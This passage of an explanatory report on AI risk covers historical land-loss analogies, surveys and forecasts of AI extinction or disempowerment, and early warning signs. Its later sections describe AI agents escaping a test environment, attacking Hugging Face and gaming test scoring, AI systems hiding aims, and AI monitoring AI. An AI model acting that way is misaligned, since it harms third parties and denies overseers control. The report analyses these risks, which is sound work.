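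*on owning galaxies* replies that AIs could respect one another's property but not people's, or could persuade people to sign their property away legally. Assadi's argument also offers little reassurance to people who own nothing, because an AI could respect all property rights and still stop paying them benefits.

### Two ways to lose land

The Cherokee lost land they held under treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia gave Cherokee land to settlers by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the east. Soldiers began removing the Cherokee in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

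The taking of Cherokee land counts against Assadi's argument, because it did not make property insecure for the settlers, who easily distinguished between their own rights and other people's. AIs could distinguish between machines and humans just as easily. They might be more cautious if they differed so much from one another that none could be sure it would not be in the next group to lose its rights.

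Other Native Americans lost land partly through sales. An 1887 law divided many reservations into private plots and barred the owners from selling them for 25 years. A 1906 law let officials lift this protection early. The owners then had to pay property tax, and many sold their land or lost it because they couldn't pay. By 1934, Native American landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million, though the government had taken much of the lost land directly as "surplus". Lawmakers who came to depend on AI could likewise lift a ban on selling farmland to AIs.

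People today start from a stronger position than Native Americans did, because they write the laws that AIs would have to obey and they own the machines. Native Americans were a minority in a country where most of them could not vote, and settlers had been taking their land for generations.

But if people did lose their land to machines, they might be worse off than the Native Americans whom settlers displaced. The settlers were human and could change their minds, and Congress ended the division of reservations in 1934. The settlers also used much of the land to grow food that the people they displaced could eat. The Cherokee farmed again in what is now Oklahoma, and the Cherokee Nation has more than 450,000 citizens today. If machines covered the world's fields with solar panels, those fields would grow no food, and people might have nowhere left to plant their own.

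## What forecasts and observations show

Thousands of people have given numerical estimates of the danger from AI, and such estimates made headlines in September 2026. Many of them don't show whether the respondent expects humans to lose their influence or their lives, because the question covered both outcomes.

### One answer for two outcomes

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, regularly surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

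Suppose a forecaster gives an AI takeover a 40 per cent chance and expects any takeover to be permanent. Like Ryan Greenblatt, she thinks a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. She also sees a 15 per cent chance that people gradually lose all influence without a takeover and without dying out. Her honest answer depends on what someone asks her:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI kill everyone? | 10% |
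| Will AI take over? | 40% |
| Will AI take over and leave some people alive? | 30% |
| Will AI cause extinction or permanent disempowerment? | 55% |

A newspaper could report the same person's p(doom) as 10, 40 or 55 per cent, depending on which outcomes it counts as doom. Readers also can't work out the separate probabilities from a combined answer. Someone who answers 10 per cent to AI Impacts' question, which covers both extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment, might give extinction a 10 per cent chance or no chance at all.

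### What AI researchers answered

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers. They put one of three versions of the question to each person who answered this part of the survey:

| What AI might do | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
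| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The answers are also inconsistent as a group. People who read about losing control of AI gave higher numbers than people who read about AI advances of any kind, even though losing control is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster. The gap between the two means is probably too large to be chance, so mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

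The format of a question also affects the answers. When researchers instead divided 100 per cent among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one, they gave the worst category an average of only 9 per cent. Grace and colleagues also cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower answers.

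AI Impacts collected its next round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 per cent, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The doubling may overstate how much opinion changed, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a few changed answers can move the median from 5 to 10. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

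The answers to the AI Impacts survey were more than 18 months old when they were published. About a tenth of the invited researchers responded, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its respondents.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the question's framing inflates the danger. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was. A different survey asked researchers what worried them most, without suggesting any danger. Only 3 per cent named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence, while 7 per cent named jobs, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Both results can be true, since a person can give extinction a 10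 per cent chance and still worry more about something she thinks is almost certain.

Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey show a similar pattern. Around 70 per cent said that growing inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Going by these answers, more researchers worry about an effect of displacement than about the cause of takeover in most scenarios.

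### Forecasts of extinction alone

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, separated the outcomes in a tournament in 2022. It asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, what AI might do by 2100. Their median answers were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
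| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability for extinction is a quarter of their median for mass death, and the superforecasters' is less than a fifth. Medians from separate questions don't give exact conditional probabilities, but both groups expected most AI disasters to leave survivors. The tournament also counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left, which is easier to meet than this report's definition.

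The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures reflect what people thought then. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and no one has a track record of forecasting human extinction. In late spring 2026 the institute asked a panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That question excludes takeovers in which few people die and includes disasters that 90 per cent of people survive.

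Other studies use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks. They gave 18 of those risks a more than 10 per cent chance each of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practice does not change. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a financial crash in which nobody died could qualify. A million people is about one person in 8,300, and $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gave the study's definition of catastrophe, but it cited the result alongside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI could kill everyone and reduced the 18 findings to a single 10 per cent chance.

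### What the public thinks

Members of the public seem to distinguish losing control of AI from being killed by it, at least when pollsters ask about the two separately. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In it, 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 per cent thought the same of AI destroying humanity. At least one respondent in ten therefore thought loss of control likely but did not say the same of destruction. Some who thought destruction likely may have taken "destroy humanity" to mean ruining society, not killing everyone.

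Beliefs about the danger don't fully determine opinions about what to do. In AI Impacts' latest round, 34 per cent of researchers preferred faster progress, 34 per cent slower progress and 29 per cent the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted in the two years between the surveys, but they reached different people and asked different questions, so it is hard to tell by how much.

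### Hinton, Turner and others in late 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted many researchers to give their own estimates of the risk. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". At a conference in October, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance at one in three over the same period, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026).

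*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three more estimates, from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's 70 per cent is the most alarming, but it assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who thinks governments will probably step in could accept his figure and still expect humanity to survive.

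The last column of the table converts each estimate with a time limit into a constant yearly risk. If p is the chance of extinction over n years, then:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

| Person | Chance of extinction | Time limit | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% | 10 years | 1% |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | 10 years | More than 1% |
| Turner | One in three | 10 years | 4% |
| Williams | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 3 years | 33% |
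| Irving | About 50% | None given | Unknown |

None of them claimed that the risk would be the same each year. The conversion only shows how much a deadline matters. Williams's estimate is about seven times Hinton's, but the yearly risk it implies is more than thirty times as high. Irving's 50 per cent could imply a higher or lower yearly risk than Turner's estimate.

Small changes in wording can move a forecast's deadline by years. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives the period of Hubinger's forecast as the next decade, which runs to 2036, but the summary above the article uses "this decade", which leaves about four years.

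Some people name an outcome without giving a number. Nate Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he meant "literally everyone on the planet dying" and considered this the most likely outcome. Paul Christiano instead warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He argued in 2023 that an AI might spare people if it cared about them even slightly, so he sees loss of control and extinction as very different outcomes. But the headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presents his comment as support for a warning about extinction.

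A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote in January 2026 that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct", and that this might be more likely than not. The comment, in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), covers both a sudden takeover and a gradual decline. It is a much stronger claim than a 50 per cent answer to AI Impacts' question, because it would imply that extinction itself is probable, while the question covers extinction *or* disempowerment.

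All these people spoke during a public argument, and journalists had more reason to quote a frightening number than a dull one. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of three AI companies, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges the group isn't representative, since it found them through its own contacts and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

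### Asking the machines

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question in November 2026. The median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent among the researchers surveyed in 2023.

The apparent consensus probably doesn't reflect 241 separate judgements, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including published surveys. Kauk found that 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or something similar. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. This could be because they are more capable, or because companies train their models differently.

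The models also chose the most likely cause from a list of four. They picked loss of control over AI in 88 per cent of answers and a competitive race in 10 per cent. The competitive race category included companies automating human labour and AIs displacing people through evolution. The models' answers therefore favoured a takeover over the slow processes that Hendrycks and Kulveit describe, though they may only repeat the story that people tell most often.

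### Signs to look for

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that predictions of extinction can't be tested. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she said. Nobody could check a forecast of human extinction after it came true, but each scenario also implies earlier events that people can look for.

| Scenario | What should appear early | What else could explain it |
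|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Fewer jobs in work that AI can do, and a falling share of income for workers | A recession, foreign competition or changes in the law |
| Takeover | AI systems that exceed their authority, gather access or resources, and hide it | Badly designed tests, or an AI that wants only to finish its task |
| Extinction through machine industry | Factories, mines and power plants that can grow without people | Ordinary automation that people still control |
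| Coexistence | Displaced people who keep their income and rights, and AI systems that accept correction | An AI that is waiting until it can win |

Some early steps towards human extinction would be hard to hide. Thomas Larsen, one of *AI 2027*'s writers, told Scripps News that a cleverer AI might trick someone into making a deadly virus for it. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that such work would be more likely to fail than succeed, and compared it to building with Lego without instructions. If he is right, an AI would need practice, which would leave physical traces. An AI that greatly improved its methods before trying might leave fewer.

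### Jobs, firms and wages

If AI is displacing workers, the effect should show up first in jobs that current systems already do well. In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published the first version of a study based on American payroll records. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older people in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

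Technology companies had other reasons to hire fewer young people in those years, since interest rates had risen and many firms had overhired during the pandemic. The economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firms. Their result fits the early stage of displacement, in which companies keep experienced staff and stop training new ones. However, a fall of this size among the youngest workers is still far from people in general losing their place in the economy.

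Firms have adopted AI quickly from a low base. In September 2023, just under 4 per cent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By mid-2025 the figure was about 9 per cent. The survey counts a bakery whose owner writes adverts with a chatbot the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department, so it can't show how much work people have lost. According to Portfolio.hu, a panel of experts expects generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median guess is 10 per cent. The workers it assists could keep their jobs and get more done.

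Labour's share of income would be a better sign of relative disempowerment, because it can fall while wages rise. But it was falling before chatbots could have had any effect. On the official US measure for nonfarm businesses, it dropped from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent in 2016. Economists have blamed foreign competition, earlier machines and the growing power of large firms. A further decline would be consistent with displacement by AI but would not prove it.

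AI could also displace the people who build and check it, which matters for takeover too. Some experimental systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cautions that such results don't in themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Turner pointed out that some laboratories now use one AI system to monitor another, according to RadarOnline. This saves staff a great deal of reading, but they then know less about what either system is doing. If the systems were misaligned, the people who might have noticed would no longer be checking them.

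David Krueger, who runs a non-profit working on large-scale AI risks, thinks people are already giving up power as they automate more of the economy. He told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly let AI decide even whom to kill in war. The article also lists more ordinary examples, such as AI agents that contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. People could still easily take back control of most of these decisions, so this counts as displacement but not yet as permanent disempowerment.

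### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 suggested what an AI takeover might look like. During a test of their hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack, SMARTmania reports. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know the attack was happening, according to Insider.gr. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

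The attack fits a takeover scenario in several ways. Nobody had authorised it, and the agents worked together in large numbers. They also sought unauthorised access because it was useful for something else, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts.

The agents' aims were less alarming. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored and get around it. That is serious, but it probably doesn't indicate a plan to take control. An aim that concerns one test may disappear when the test ends. A takeover lasting years would require an aim that persists, and nobody has established that current models have one.

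The agents' limited aim is only partly reassuring. Their attack harmed another company, whether or not the motive counts as power-seeking. A much more capable AI with the same habits could do far more damage while trying to get a high score. If companies keep rewarding high scores, each new system may have its own reason to break the rules, even if no aim carries over from one system to the next.

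In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what traits at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have in 2043. About 82 per cent thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely of the eleven traits, and it was the only one to which the typical respondent gave less than an even chance. The July agents found an unexpected way to achieve a goal. If unauthorised access to computers counts as power, they also took actions to attain power within three years of the survey, though most researchers had doubted that AI systems would do so by 2043.

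Researchers' forecasts of AI's general abilities have also moved earlier. In 2016, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024, they had brought that date forward to 2042. Yet when AI Impacts asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the answer was 2098. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see why any occupation would remain beyond them for another 56 years, and Grace and colleagues couldn't fully explain a similar gap in earlier rounds. This inconsistency makes the survey a poor guide to when displacement might be complete.

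### How much the evidence should change anyone's mind

An observation favours one explanation over another only if that explanation made it more likely. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance that advanced models have lasting aims that would lead them to seek power. She thinks an incident like the one in July had a 90 per cent chance of happening if they do, and a 60 per cent chance if they care only about the task in front of them. After the incident, her estimate should be:

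(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

These numbers are invented, but the modest rise from 20 to 27 per cent is typical of evidence that fits two explanations almost equally well. Someone who put the chance of task-focused agents behaving like this at 5 per cent instead of 60 should raise her estimate from 20 to about 82 per cent. People can therefore reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same investigation, depending on how they expected harmless systems to behave.

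A year with few reported incidents wouldn't have been strong evidence of safety either, because developers can disclose only what they detect, and an AI that was good at hiding its aims would leave few incidents to detect. But if both incidents and their absence count as signs of a coming takeover, the theory can't be tested, as Khlaaf complained.

Job losses are even weaker evidence of whether people will survive. They are as consistent with Grace's path to extinction as with a world where machines do the work and everyone lives on a generous pension. How people fare after losing their jobs would be more informative. If governments kept paying them well when they could no longer strike and their taxes no longer mattered, that would count against the fear that institutions stop serving people they don't need.

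The most useful evidence about takeover would be agents that kept pursuing the same unauthorised goal across unrelated tasks, without instructions or rewards that encouraged it. Trying to pass a test would no longer explain their behaviour. But this evidence still wouldn't show what they would do with people after taking over.
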